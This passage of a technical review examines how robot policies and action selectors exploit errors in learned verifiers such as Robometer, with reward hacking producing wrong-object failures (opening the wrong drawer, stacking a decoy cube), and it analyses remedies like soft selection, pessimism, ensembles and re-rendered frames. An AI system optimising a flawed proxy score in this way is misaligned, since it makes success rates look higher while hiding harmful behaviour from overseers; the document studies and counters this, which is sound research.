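The guarantee for executing the top plan gets worse as N grows because the possible error grows as √(N − 1), while the highest of N normally distributed scores rises above the mean only roughly as √(2 log N). If σ is half the standard deviation of the scores, the guarantee is about +0.2 standard deviations for five plans, −1.9 for 75 and −5 for 256. The growth with √N describes the worst case, as in the bound of Huang and colleagues.

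The bound uses the chi-squared divergence because only the spread of the errors is known. A bound based on the KL divergence would also work if extreme errors were rare enough, but it is risky to assume that they are. *Catastrophic Goodhart* shows that when errors have heavy tails, some policies can get arbitrarily high reward under a KL penalty without being any more useful than the original policy.

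If J is converted into the scorer's units by least squares, the error spread σₑ equals sd(Ĵ) · √(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation. The no-search threshold is therefore at ρ = 0, and some gain is certifiable exactly when ρ is positive. For the drawer scorer, with ρ = 0.07, the error spread is 99.8% of the score spread, which leaves room for almost no search.

Bakshi and Bose tested the rule at 2,042 states, giving it the true error spread. It lost at none of them and gained between 0.05 and 0.53 standard deviations on average across settings. Hard exponential search gained more on average in ten of the thirteen settings, but lost between 1.6 and 8.0 standard deviations at its worst state. An arm that replans 150 times per episode has many chances to reach such a state. A deployed robot would have to estimate the error spread. The theorem also covers only the choice among plans at one state,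 so its guarantee would not have prevented the losses beyond the 20-step horizon on the plate task.

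## Selecting actions compared with training the weights against the same critic

Bakshi and Bose did not change the cloned policy's weights, but harder search still made the robot worse on most tasks. The usual alternative is to train the weights by reinforcement learning against a learned score. In October 2026, Luo and colleagues did this with two reward models that could also serve as run-time verifiers. In other experiments, they froze the policy and trained a small selector to choose its noise inputs. In both setups the robot often learned to act on the wrong object, and the largest increases in this error came with the frozen policy.

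### Two critics that score videos

Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) built *Robometer*, a reward model based on a vision-language model with four billion parameters. They trained it on more than a million recordings from 21 kinds of robot, including many failed attempts. Given a video and an instruction, Robometer estimates how far the task has progressed and how likely the task is to be complete. Liang and colleagues report that policies trained with it succeeded 2.4 to 4.5 times as often as those trained with the best alternative.

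Their training data did include videos with the wrong instruction. They paired videos of two different tasks, kept one instruction, and set the progress target to zero for the video that didn't match it. Most such pairs probably show entirely different tasks, such as opening a drawer and picking up a cup. A model can tell those apart without learning which of two drawers an instruction means.

A test by Luo and colleagues fits this explanation. They took stored videos of a robot at a cabinet and changed only the instruction. With "pick up the cup", the average scores fell to between 0.01 and 0.02. With "open the top drawer", videos in which the robot opened the middle drawer averaged 0.75, higher than the 0.60 average for those in which it opened the top drawer.

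The other critic, RoboReward-8B, rates a video from 1 to 5. *RoboReward* (2026) reports that it had the best overall accuracy of 22 models on a benchmark with human-checked labels, but warns that even small reward mistakes can affect how a policy improves. When the instruction was to open the top drawer, RoboReward-8B, too, gave slightly higher ratings to robots that had opened the middle one (4.91 against 4.83).

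### Training the weights

Luo and colleagues started from a diffusion policy trained on demonstrations of opening the middle drawer. It generates action chunks from noise, much as a flow-matching policy does. They then trained the 252 million weights of its denoising network with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement-learning algorithm. Each run consisted of 40 rounds of 126 simulated episodes. The reward at the end of each episode was Robometer's estimate of the probability that the task was complete. In a control, the reward was how far the middle drawer had actually opened.

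An episode counted as a success if the middle drawer ended at least 54 mm open. It was a wrong-object failure if the middle drawer fell short of that and the robot pulled the upper drawer, which started partly open, more than 20 mm further. Before training, 17.2% of episodes were successes and 14.1% were wrong-object failures. The table gives the changes in percentage points, with 95% intervals of roughly three to five points either way.

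| Reward used in training | Runs | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robometer's completion probability | 5 | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| Robometer's published training recipe | 3 | +5.7 | +11.1 |
| RoboReward-8B | 3 | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| True completion | 5 | +13.9 | +1.6 |

The published recipe rewards progress at every step and ends the episode once the estimated probability of completion exceeds 0.6. In a set of stored drawer episodes, the estimate passed that threshold in 73% of successes but 89% of wrong-object failures, so the recipe doesn't avoid the problem.

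Three further runs with each of Robometer and true completion gave similar results. Over all eight runs per reward, the rate of wrong-object failures was 8.3 points higher with Robometer than with true completion. Robometer's ten-point rise in success also overstates the improvement, because about half of it came from episodes in which the robot opened the middle drawer and also pulled the upper one. With true completion, the rise was larger and such episodes made up about a quarter of it.

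The policies moved almost equally far from their starting points, by 2.46 nats per decision with Robometer as the reward and 2.33 with true completion, so the difference in outcomes came from which behaviour each reward scored highly. By the best-of-N formula, 2.46 nats is roughly equivalent to picking the best of 31 candidates at every decision. This figure overstates how far the finished actions moved, because the measurement also counts changes in the intermediate denoising steps.

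Luo and colleagues then ran the policies, without further training, on a real Franka arm facing a cabinet built to match the simulated one. Each figure comes from 120 trials.

| Policy on the real arm | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement training | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Trained with Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Trained with true completion | 20.0% | 10.0% |

The 14.2-point gap in wrong-object failures has a 95% interval of about 4 to 25 points, so its direction is fairly clear, though its size is uncertain. Robometer did not choose any actions during these trials, and its error was already in the weights.

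### Which outcomes grow

Robometer scored a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure 85% of the time overall, but only 54% of the time when the comparison was limited to wrong-object failures. The overall figure was high because most failures were episodes in which the robot opened neither drawer, and Robometer gave those low scores.

Luo and colleagues explain the training results with the exponential tilt, the solution to KL-penalised reinforcement learning, applied to whole episodes. If an outcome c makes up a share p(c) of the initial episodes, its share after the tilt is

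p(c) · M(c)/M

where M(c) is the average of exp(r/λ) over episodes with that outcome, M is the same average over all episodes, r is the score and λ is the temperature. When λ is large, exp(r/λ) is close to 1 + r/λ, and the share changes by a factor of about

1 + (r̄(c) − r̄)/λ

where r̄(c) is the outcome's mean score and r̄ is the overall mean. Under weak optimisation, an outcome therefore grows if its mean score is above that of the episodes it competes with. It doesn't have to outscore success.

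On the drawer task, the average score was 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-object failures and 0.32 for all episodes, which implies an average of about 0.18 for the remaining failures. To illustrate, suppose every episode gets the average score for its outcome and we apply a tilt with λ = 0.25.

| Outcome | Share before | Score | exp(r/λ) | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 17% | 0.64 | 12.9 | 42% |
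| Wrong-object failure | 14% | 0.61 | 11.5 | 31% |
| Other failure | 69% | 0.18 | 2.1 | 27% |

Successes and wrong-object failures both more than double, while other failures decrease. An engineer who tracked only the success rate would see a large improvement and miss the rise in wrong-object failures.

In this simplified case, stronger optimisation would eventually correct the problem. At λ = 0.01, successes would make up 96% of episodes, because they score 0.64 and the failures score 0.61. Real scores vary within each outcome, so the result of strong optimisation depends on which outcome has the highest individual scores. Luo and colleagues also trained from a second initial policy, on another cabinet layout, and that policy had already been trained using both critics. Among nearly 21,000 episodes from that policy and its trained versions, 13 of the 16 with the highest Robometer scores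 were wrong-object failures, so optimising hard enough against such scores replaces successes with failures.

The same reasoning applies to selection. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, had derived the growth condition for language models, where the unwanted outcome is agreement with a user's false belief. They also prove a version for best-of-N. The frequency of a behaviour changes by

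N · Cov(g, Fᴺ⁻¹)

where g is 1 for outputs that show the behaviour and 0 for the rest, and F is the fraction of ordinary draws that score no higher than the output. A behaviour grows if it is over-represented among the highest-scoring draws.

The formula can be checked directly for N = 2. If a robot could run two complete episodes and keep the one that Robometer scored higher, the kept episode would have a given outcome when both episodes had it, or when only one had it and scored higher. The probability of this is p² + 2p(1 − p)A, where p is the outcome's frequency and A is the chance that an episode with the outcome outscores one without it. For successes, p = 0.172 and A = 0.85, so their frequency would rise by 10.0 percentage points. If wrong-object failures outscore other failures 90% of the time, which is an assumption, their A is about 0.81 and their frequency would rise by about 7.6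 percentage points.

Choosing between two whole episodes would thus have nearly the same effect as the training did, with a divergence of at most 0.19 nats for the whole episode. A real robot can't undo an episode and keep a different one, but the calculation shows that very little selection pressure can produce this kind of error when the score covers the whole outcome.

### What an outcome competes with

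The growth rule is harder to apply when one outcome can replace only certain others. In a second simulated task, the robot had to put a bright red cube on a wooden block while a decoy cube of almost the same red stood nearby. The initial policy mostly chose a cube by its position, so stacks made with the decoy replaced stacks made with the target. Robometer gave higher scores to stacks whose cube came from one of the two positions, whether it was the target or the decoy.

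With the decoy in the favoured position, wrong stacks had an average Robometer score of 0.67 and correct ones 0.55. Training on Robometer's scores raised wrong stacks from 20% of episodes to 69%, while training on true success eliminated them. With the cubes swapped, Robometer training eliminated wrong stacks and raised success to 88%. Wrong stacks had averaged about 0.52 there, well above the mean of 0.34 for all episodes, so a comparison with that mean would have predicted that they would become more common. Luo and colleagues correctly predicted both results before training by comparing the scores of wrong stacks with those of correct ones.

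These predictions are good evidence for the rule, but to make them, someone had to study the policy and work out which outcomes could replace each other. That could be difficult with a more general policy and a cluttered scene.

### A frozen policy with a trained selector

The frozen-policy experiments are closer to run-time selection. Luo and colleagues kept the denoising network fixed and gave it one of 24 fixed noise sequences. A selector learned the probability of choosing each sequence. On the drawer task, the selector made one choice per episode and received a score from the critic at the end.

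This selector learned by reinforcement learning, over many episodes, which noise sequences tended to earn high scores. It then used those sequences without scoring alternatives, unlike best-of-N, which scores new candidates at every decision. *Steering Your Diffusion Policy with Latent Space Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a more general version, which treats the frozen policy as part of the environment and trains a second policy to supply its noise.

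The two methods share an important limit. The selector could only choose among behaviours that the frozen policy produced from the 24 noise sequences, so its choice could diverge from a uniform one by at most log 24, or about 3.2 nats.

Even so, 11 of the 20 training runs significantly increased wrong-object failures. In seven of those 11, success also fell significantly. All five runs that used Robometer on the drawer task were among the 11. The pooled results from the 224 evaluation episodes of those five runs were as follows.

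| Selector | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform choice among the noise sequences | 19% | 18% |
| Trained with Robometer | 7% | 83% |
| Trained with true completion | 77% | 4% |

These changes are much larger than those from training the weights, although the selectors trained with Robometer had diverged from uniform choice by only about 2.1 nats per episode. Part of the difference comes from the starting point, because the frozen policy was the one with earlier exposure to both critics, and Robometer scored its wrong-object failures above its successes. Another likely reason is that the selector had only 24 options, each of which affected the whole episode, so it could quickly find the ones with the highest scores. The same selector's large gain with true completion as the score supports this explanation.

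The other nine runs did not significantly increase wrong-object failures. Six of them used LIV, an older model that measures how well the final image matches the instruction, on the drawer task. In all four of its cube-stacking runs, LIV increased wrong stacks, but only when the decoy was blue rather than nearly red. Whether a critic is exploitable therefore depends on the task, the objects and the policy, so finding no exploitation on one task is weak evidence that there will be none on another.

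For the frozen policy, the tilt predicted the results fairly closely. Luo and colleagues estimated each noise sequence's average score and outcomes from episodes not produced by the trained selector, then chose the temperature that gave the same rise in score as training. Across 26 settings, the rank correlation between predicted and measured changes was 0.89 for wrong-object failures and 0.79 for success. Because the temperature was fitted to the training result, this tests predictions of how outcomes change for a given rise in score, not of how much training will raise the score.

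Luo and colleagues did not test ordinary best-of-N on the same policy. Park and colleagues did select actions with Robometer, but they reported only success.

### What each route can do that the other cannot

Training the weights can create new behaviour, unlike selecting among the original policy's proposals. The denoising process adds noise, so the policy tries small variations during training, and the updates strengthen those that score well. Later episodes use the updated policy, so after enough rounds, a movement that the original policy would never have proposed can become common.

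It is unclear how much this contributed on the drawer task. Luo and colleagues reweighted the initial policy's 512 evaluation episodes until the average Robometer score had risen as much as it did in training. This predicted a 7.2-point rise in wrong-object failures, compared with the 10.2 points measured over eight runs. New behaviour could explain the difference, but both figures have margins of error wide enough that it could also be chance. Most of the rise seems to have come from something the policy already did.

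Training also compounds over updates. In each run, 38 of the 40 rounds changed the policy. If each change raised the odds of some action by 20%, its odds would rise about 1,000-fold. Best-of-75 is limited to a factor of 75 at any one decision. Its effects can build up within an episode, but the next episode starts with the same policy.

However, training doesn't necessarily reach the best result that the initial behaviour allows. Luo and colleagues trained the weights using a verifier trained on true outcomes as the reward, and success rose by 16 points. Reweighting whole episodes to the same average reward would have raised it by 33. Reweighting assumes that successful episodes can be made more common directly, but in training the policy has to learn which actions lead to them.

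Selection has a different weakness because it applies the critic's errors anew in each scene. Suppose a critic works well in the training scenes but gives high scores to any movement towards a shiny object. A policy trained with it in scenes without shiny objects cannot learn that error. A robot that uses the same critic to select actions at run time will encounter the error as soon as a shiny object, such as a spoon, appears. Training also averages over thousands of episodes, so random errors in the score largely cancel, while selection acts on each score immediately.

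In training, Robometer scored videos of what the robot had done, whereas a video critic used at run time has to score predicted images. Errors in those predictions add to the critic's own errors.

### Retraining on selected episodes

The two approaches can be combined by using the selected actions as new training data. Zhang and Shah did this with VERITAS, their verifier, which scores each action chunk by its distance from a path drawn on the camera image. They ran the policy with selection, then used ordinary behaviour cloning to fine-tune the original policy on only the chunks from successful episodes. The resulting policy could run without the verifier.

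In simulation, training on 656 successful episodes raised average success on four tasks by 9.7 points, compared with 12.6 points from selection itself. Most of the gain from training came from stacking blocks, where success rose from 31.3% to 59.2%. The other three tasks must have gained less than four points on average.

On real robots, Zhang and Shah compared this data with human demonstrations, using 20 to 100 episodes of each, and the results were close. With 50 episodes, for example, success at putting a carrot on a plate was 70% with the robot's own data and 65% with human demonstrations. Each figure comes from only 20 trials, so the difference is a single success. The comparison supports the claim that the selected episodes are useful training data, but it is too small to establish that they are as good as human demonstrations.

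The selection that produced the real-robot data may also have been less effective than the paper's stated 35% improvement suggests. The chart in Zhang and Shah's published version shows the unaided policies succeeding in 34% to 42% of trials and VERITAS in 56% to 60%. The average gain is about 21 percentage points, or 59% in relative terms, and neither matches the stated 35%.

Fine-tuning puts whatever the verifier favoured into the weights. Selecting from five candidates can make an action chunk up to five times as likely. If the fine-tuned policy reproduced that change and supplied the candidates for another round, the same preference could make the chunk up to 25 times as likely as it was originally. The reported experiments fine-tune the original policy once for each dataset, so they don't test this compounding.

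Discarding failures gives some protection if something other than the verifier judges success. If VERITAS drew its path to the wrong object and the robot followed it, the episode would fail and never enter the training data. But the filter can't remove unwanted behaviour from episodes that succeed. In Luo and colleagues' drawer experiment, it would have kept every episode in which the robot opened the middle drawer and also pulled the upper one.

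Zhang and Shah do not report checking whether the fine-tuned policy inherited the verifier's errors. They measured success rates but not wrong-object failures, collisions or disturbance to other objects. They also did not fine-tune a policy on successful episodes collected without the verifier. That control would help separate the effects of the verifier's preferences from those of training on successes.

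## Ways to reduce exploitation

It is better to limit a verifier's errors before using it to train a policy. An engineer can select less aggressively for high scores, recalibrate the scores, subtract a penalty for uncertainty, or correct the verifier. Researchers have tried all of these, some on robots and some only on language models, but none worked for every kind of error.

### Softer selection

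Khattar and colleagues tested soft best-of-N on their 60 simulated tasks with N fixed at 75. The robot executes candidate i with probability proportional to exp(ηRᵢ/σ), where Rᵢ is the candidate's score and σ is the typical spread of scores at one decision. They estimated σ once for each verifier error. A larger η makes the robot favor higher-scoring candidates more strongly.

| Verifier error | η | Safe completion, best-of-75 → soft | Episodes with a violation |
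|---|---|---|---|
| Under-responsive arm | 16 | 48.7% → 53.0% | 7.8% → 5.2% |
| Over-responsive arm | 8 | 47.8% → 52.2% | 9.5% → 7.2% |
| Position noise | 2 | 44.5% → 45.8% | 9.8% → 8.2% |

The two larger gains in safe completion are each about one and a half standard errors. They are also somewhat optimistic, because Khattar and colleagues tried four values of η on the same tasks and highlight these gains. At η = 0.5, selection was so soft that most of its benefit disappeared.

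Even with η = 16, soft selection strongly favors the top candidate when the candidates clearly differ. The highest of 75 normally distributed scores exceeds the second highest by about 0.4 standard deviations on average, which makes the top candidate several hundred times as likely to be chosen as the runner-up. But σ is an average over many decisions, so where the scores vary only a tenth as much, the same rule makes the top candidate less than twice as likely to be chosen as the second. Soft selection therefore mostly stops the robot from acting on tiny differences in score.

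A softer choice can't recover information that the scores don't contain, which could explain why it did little against position noise. Position noise inflated the selected actions' scores by about one and a half times σ. The two errors in the arm's response inflated them by about a quarter of σ, so large differences in score were still informative.

Unexpectedly, both verifiers that mispredict the arm led to more safe completions with soft selection than the perfect verifier did with ordinary best-of-75 (49.8%). This may be chance, or it may mean that strictly maximising a five-step score is slightly harmful even when the score is accurate. In that case, soft selection does more than correct for the verifier's errors. Testing the perfect verifier with soft selection would help distinguish between these explanations.

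### How soft the choice should be

The right amount of selection depends on the verifier. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, treat it as a quantity to tune, and call the method hedging. Let u be the fraction of ordinary draws that score no higher than a given candidate, and let r(u) be the average true reward of candidates at that rank. Best-of-N then earns ∫ N uᴺ⁻¹ r(u) du on average. Setting the derivative with respect to N to zero gives the condition for the best N:

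∫₀¹ r(u) · (1 + N log u) · uᴺ⁻¹ du = 0

Khalaf and colleagues prove that the average true reward has at most one turning point as N grows, so it can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. Their algorithm, HedgeTune, finds the turning point numerically from a sample of outputs that have both proxy and true scores. Another version finds the best temperature for soft best-of-N.

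Suppose a verifier ranks 95% of a robot's action chunks correctly but gives its highest scores to the other 5%, which are worthless. Let the true reward of a correctly ranked chunk be r(u) = u, where u is the fraction of chunks the verifier scores lower. If the robot samples N candidates and executes the one with the highest score, the average true reward is N/(N + 1) · 0.95ᴺ⁺¹. This average rises from 0.45 with one candidate to 0.62 with four, then falls to 0.02 with 75.

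Khalaf and colleagues introduced a similar error in a language experiment by reversing the proxy's ranking of the top 5% of 60,000 responses to one prompt. With about 50 or more samples, soft best-of-N at the best temperature achieved about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-N. In their tests with trained reward models, some proxies conflicted with the true reward throughout, and in those cases the best setting was no selection at all.

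HedgeTune would be harder to use on a robot. It needs true rewards for many outputs, and a robot can execute only one candidate from each state unless a simulator can reset the scene. The theorem covers one fixed distribution of candidates, but a robot reaches many states, each with its own best N. Because N also affects which states the robot reaches, its average performance could peak at several values of N.

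### Pessimism at run time

In best-of-N, N sets both the amount of computation and the selection pressure. Huang and colleagues separate the two in inference-time pessimism, an algorithm for language models. It weights an output with score R by max(0, (R − c)/λ), the linear rule that Bakshi and Bose found to be worst-case optimal for a planner. The algorithm draws N outputs to estimate the cutoff c, then draws new ones and accepts each with a probability proportional to its weight. λ sets the degree of caution, and N only has to be large enough for a good approximation.

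Here ε is the score's typical error on ordinary draws, and C measures how rarely the base policy produces good outputs. If λ is close to ε/√C, the expected shortfall against a good policy is at most a constant times √C · ε, and this guarantee doesn't worsen as N grows. Huang and colleagues also prove that no method can improve on this bound in the worst case, except by a constant factor.

They tested the algorithm on Phi-3-Mini, a small language model, with three sets of questions and four reward models. On school mathematics with the weakest reward model, best-of-N lowered accuracy by 5.6%, while pessimism raised it by 0.9%, about the size of the margin of error. Pessimism did better than best-of-N in eight of the twelve combinations and was never more than one point worse. It made little difference when the reward model was good.

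This method may require too many candidates for a robot. For C = 5 and ε = 0.05, with rewards between 0 and 1, the theory requires roughly 300 candidates per decision, up to a constant factor. Robots that use VLA models normally draw far fewer. Bakshi and Bose also found that drawing one plan from such weights worked poorly in their planner. Its return on HalfCheetah was between 167 and 265, compared with 412 for the cloned policy alone, because it lost the benefit of averaging many noisy plans.

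### Reweighting the parts of a score

Soft selection leaves the score unchanged. If a verifier predicts progress well but safety badly, or the reverse, changing the weight of each part could help. Wang and colleagues developed a method for this called SLOP (sharpened logarithmic opinion pool), which applies soft selection to a weighted sum of several models' scores. The weights come from gradient ascent on the average true reward of saved candidates. A weight can be negative, so that a high score from a usually wrong scorer lowers a candidate's total.

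In one test, four small language models scored answers to school mathematics problems, with weights fitted on 200 questions. When Qwen2-1.5B generated the answers, accuracy was 44% for a single sample, 63% with the most successful version of best-of-N, and 64% with SLOP. When the strongest of the four models generated the answers, SLOP did no better than best-of-N.

Khattar and colleagues fitted one pair of weights for each verifier error. The table compares soft selection at η = 16 using the original equal weights and using the fitted weights.

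| Verifier error | Fitted weight on safety | Fitted weight on progress | Safe completion | Episodes with a violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position noise | 0 | 8.4 | 45.5% → 47.7% | 8.5% → 9.2% |
| Under-responsive arm | 6.8 | 5.4 | 54.2% → 48.8% | 3.2% → 5.1% |
| Over-responsive arm | 5.8 | 12.1 | 52.3% → 53.9% | 5.4% → 4.4% |

The fitted weights helped most on the hardest human-safety tasks with the over-responsive arm, where adding candidates had previously made results worse. At N = 75, the robot completed 43 of 50 episodes safely, compared with 34 using equal weights, and the number of episodes with violations fell from six to two. Across all the tasks held out from fitting, the gain with that verifier was small, and results got worse with the under-responsive arm.

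The weights themselves don't explain these changes. Violations fell for the over-responsive arm even though the fit gave safety less than half the weight of progress, and rose for the under-responsive arm even though it gave safety more weight. A more likely explanation is that calibration also changed how sharp the selection was. The fitted weights replaced the scaling by σ, so selection for the under-responsive arm became about a quarter as sensitive to differences in progress. The fit for each of these two errors also used just 90 decisions from three tasks.

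With position noise, the fitted rule gives no weight to predicted violations. Violations are rare, so they have little effect on the average reward, and a fit that maximises the average can make the robot less safe in exchange for slightly faster progress. An engineer who cares about rare accidents would have to give them much more weight in the calibration target.

### Calibrating search on the planner's own proposals

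Bakshi and Bose's theorem tells a planner how hard it can safely search if it knows the spread of its scorer's errors across the proposals. Their Algorithm 1 estimates that spread from 100 pairs of the planner's own proposals. Someone ranks each pair, and c is the share of pairs that the scorer puts in the same order. If true returns and scores are jointly normal, their correlation is

ρ̂ = sin(π(c − ½))

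At each step, the planner multiplies the standard deviation of its current scores by √(1 − ρ̂²) and uses the result as the error spread in the theorem's rule. If the scorer agrees on 75 of the 100 pairs, ρ̂ is 0.71 and the planner searches fairly hard. If it agrees on 60, ρ̂ is 0.31 and the planner searches lightly. If it agrees on 50 or fewer, the planner averages its proposals instead of searching.

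Bakshi and Bose first ranked the pairs by true return, which a deployed robot could not do. With five separate calibration sets, the robot opened the drawer and slid the plate in all 50 runs of each task. It kept 94% of the cloned policy's return on the drawer and 86% on the plate. Hard search on the same scorers succeeded in eight of ten runs on the drawer and six of ten on the plate. With the scorer trained on human labels, every calibration set correctly led the planner not to search.

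These are good results for a safeguard, but on both arm tasks the robot would have done better by running the cloned policy directly, because the planner's noise lowers performance even without search. The caution also reduces performance where search is useful. On HalfCheetah, the calibrated planner achieved a return of 357, compared with 521 for a different automatic rule for setting the temperature, and it lost some of the gain on the window task.

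With one hundred pairs, the standard error of c is about 0.05, which for a weak scorer means an error of about 0.16 in the correlation. Using the lower end of the confidence interval for c reduces the losses further but also gives up more of the gain.

Choosing who ranks the calibration pairs is harder, because a person who shares the scorer's mistakes will agree with it where it is wrong and make it look more accurate than it is. When the author whose labels had trained the drawer scorer also ranked the pairs, the planner relied too heavily on the scorer, and the drawer opened in only five of ten runs. With the other author's rankings, the planner barely searched and opened the drawer in every run.

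Ties made this worse because both authors judged about 70% of the pairs to be ties, which left only the easy pairs, on which the scorer agreed with them more often. Correcting for the share of ties restored ten successes out of ten with the first author's rankings.

### Penalties for doubt

A verifier can also give lower scores to candidates that are poorly covered by its training data. Cal-QL's conservative term does this during training, which may be why V-GPS still performed well with more candidates when it used Cal-QL than when it used the IQL critic.

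Bakshi and Bose used an ensemble to estimate uncertainty at run time. They trained five scorers on the same labels from different random starting points, and scored each plan by the average of the five scores minus their standard deviation. Under hard search on the drawer task with synthetic labels, the ensemble raised the return from 504 to 801 and opened the drawer in all ten runs, but with human labels it did so in only one of ten. On the plate task its return was 406, no better than the 436 from a single scorer.

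Bakshi and Bose argue that the penalty works only where the scorers disagree. With synthetic labels on the drawer task, the five scorers disagreed in the unfamiliar states that search reached. On the plate task and with human labels, the scorers mostly made the same mistakes, and their disagreement understated the true spread of the errors by a factor of up to 2.8.

A formula from Wang and colleagues shows how quickly shared mistakes reduce an ensemble's value. If m equally good scorers have errors with a correlation of ρ between each pair, together they are worth

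m/(1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent scorers. Five scorers with a correlation of 0.8 are worth about 1.2. Training a sixth on the same labels would add almost nothing, whereas one that used different data or a different kind of evidence might help considerably.

A third kind of penalty depends on how unfamiliar an action is. Anti-exploration methods subtract the bonus that exploration methods in reinforcement learning add for unfamiliar actions. *Steering Vision-Language-Action Models as Anti-Exploration*, a December 2025 paper that *Verify, Act, Distill* cites, applies this idea to VLA models. The distance term in VGAS uses a similar principle.

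Such a penalty should work well against a scorer that overrates unvisited states, like the one that sent the arm into an empty corner of its workspace. But scorers don't always overrate unfamiliar states. On Bakshi and Bose's window task, most states lay outside the labelled data even without search, and search still helped. A penalty can also miss scoring errors on familiar actions. If the training data include many demonstrations of opening the upper drawer, that movement will look familiar even when the instruction is to open the middle one, unless the measure of familiarity accounts for the instruction.

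### Labels from the search itself

The remedies so far are meant to limit the effect of the verifier's errors. Bakshi and Bose also tried to remove the errors themselves by labelling the behaviour that search produces. They trained a scorer on 250 pairs of recorded drawer segments, let the planner search against it, and labelled 250 new pairs from the resulting episodes. A scorer trained on all 500 pairs returned 834 under hard search, compared with 504 for one trained on 500 recorded pairs. Combined with the cautious ensemble, it returned 975, above the cloned policy's 898 and about the same as with 2,000 recorded pairs.

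Bakshi and Bose prove that, for scorers that are linear in known features, the number of labels needed to certify any gain grows in proportion to how much more the proposals vary than the labelled pairs did. Labels from the planner's own episodes narrow that gap directly.

Labelling the planner's proposals and retraining on them helped more than the other remedies tested, but this was on only one task and with a program as the labeller. People might do less well, since the two authors couldn't tell many of the proposals apart. Retraining also changes the search, which may then find new errors, so one round of labelling may not be enough.

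Luo and colleagues report a related result for their frozen policy, whose selector had learned to open the wrong drawer. They trained a success classifier for this task on simulator-labelled data that included episodes from policies already optimised against learned rewards, then multiplied Robometer's score by the classifier's. Over the same 224 evaluation episodes, training selectors on the product instead of on Robometer alone raised the success rate from 7% to 82% and cut wrong-object failures from 83% to 6%. When they trained the policy's weights, however, the classifier did just as well without Robometer, so it probably accounts for most of the improvement with the frozen policy too.

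### Checking and repairing a critic that confuses objects

Training a classifier for every task is laborious, so Luo and colleagues propose a check that takes less work and is run before optimisation. The engineer collects one batch of episodes from the initial policy, labels each as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure, and scores it. If wrong-object failures score higher on average than the episodes they compete with, that is a warning of exploitation. The check needs between 120 and 512 episodes, compared with 5,040 for a single training run.

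The check's prediction was correct in all nine studies, and in seven of them it was made before training. On videos from the real arm, Robometer gave the initial policy's wrong-object failures an average score of 0.59, compared with 0.10 over all trials, so the check would have given a warning there too. However, the check only finds failures that someone has thought to label, and it needs a policy that already produces some of them.

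Luo and colleagues found that optimising less strongly did not fix this error. Wrong-object failures increased with distance from the initial policy at every checkpoint, so stopping early only made the increase smaller. They also tried subtracting the score Robometer gave when the instruction named the other drawer. The difference ranked wrong-object failures above successes, because Robometer couldn't match either instruction to the correct drawer.

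Their repair changes the images instead. After an episode, the software copies the simulator's state, returns every object the instruction doesn't name to its initial position, and renders the frames again. Robometer then scores the new frames. If the robot opened the upper drawer, the new frames show the drawer in its original position, so little seems to have happened in the episode.

| Change in percentage points on the drawer task | Success | Wrong-object failures |
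|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| Robometer on re-rendered frames | +14.1 | +1.9 |
| True completion | +13.9 | +1.6 |

On the cube-stacking task, the repair eliminated wrong stacks and raised success from 19% to 82%. On the real arm, policies trained this way had wrong-object failures in 10.8% of trials, compared with 24.2% for Robometer. A control that re-rendered the frames without moving anything still increased wrong-object failures, so the benefit came from resetting the objects.

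These results come from training the weights, and the repair requires a simulator that knows where every object is. A run-time verifier that simulates each candidate, like that of Khattar and colleagues, could plausibly apply the repair to the predicted scene. A verifier that works only from camera images would first have to identify the other objects and edit them out of its predictions. The repair would also have to change for tasks in which the robot needs to move an object that the instruction doesn't mention, such as a box blocking a drawer, because resetting the box would erase part of a successful attempt.

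### Which remedy suits which error

| Verifier error | What helped most | What helped little or did harm |
|---|---|---|
| Large random noise in each prediction | Nothing tested helped much | Soft selection; fitted weights, which also raised violations |
| Small, systematic errors in predicted motion | Soft selection, modestly | Fitted weights with the under-responsive arm |
| High scores for unfamiliar states | Labels from the search; a cautious ensemble | Linear weights with a fixed temperature |
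| No reliable order among similar candidates | Not searching | A cautious ensemble; softer weights at a fixed temperature |
| Confusion between objects | Re-rendered frames; a classifier trained on true outcomes | Weaker optimisation |

Softer selection helps when errors matter only between candidates with nearly equal scores. It can't correct a large, consistent preference, because the candidate the verifier scores highest remains the most likely choice at every decision. Ensembles help when errors differ between scorers. When every scorer lacks the same information, as with the human drawer labels, someone has to supply it or the robot has to stop selecting among candidates.

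Random noise should be the easiest error to reduce, although none of these remedies targets it directly. If a verifier's position errors are independent, averaging four predictions for each candidate would halve them but require four times as much computation. Averaging would not correct a verifier that consistently mistakes one drawer for another.

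## Testing and certifying a robot that selects its actions

To choose among these remedies, an engineer has to know which errors a verifier makes and how they affect the robot, and testing the policy alone can't show this.

### What has to be tested

The phrase "trained only by imitation" describes how a policy got its weights. Once an engineer adds a selector, the robot's behaviour also depends on the sampler that draws the candidates, the verifier that scores them, the number of candidates N and, in soft selection, the temperature. Changing any of these can change what the robot does even when the weights stay the same. In the experiments of Khattar and colleagues, for example, violations were about twice as common with flawed verifiers as with an accurate one.

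Some of these changes are easy to miss. If an update to the verifier doubled every score, ordinary best-of-N would choose as before, but soft selection at the same temperature would become twice as sensitive to differences in score. If the software draws as many candidates as it can in a fixed time, a faster processor raises N without anyone intending it. A test result therefore applies only to the configuration tested, and the version number of the weights isn't enough to identify that configuration.

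### Three ways to judge a verifier

Wan and colleagues found three ways to measure how far a verifier can be trusted. Their survey covers human judges, written rules, trained models and a policy's own signals.

The most common measure of a verifier is its agreement with human labels on a fixed set of recordings. This is a poor guide to how well it ranks new proposals, and it doesn't show whether the verifier or the person was wrong when they disagreed. The agreement rate is often reported without a margin of error, although 90% agreement on 100 clips is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 83% to 94%. It also applies only to the kind of recording tested. Wan and colleagues cite GE-Sim 2.0, a project that tested one verifier on real videos and on videos of the same tasks generated by a learned simulator. The two accuracies differed by eight points, which the project attributed to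 flaws in the generated videos. Accuracy on real recordings may therefore overstate how well a verifier scores predicted images.

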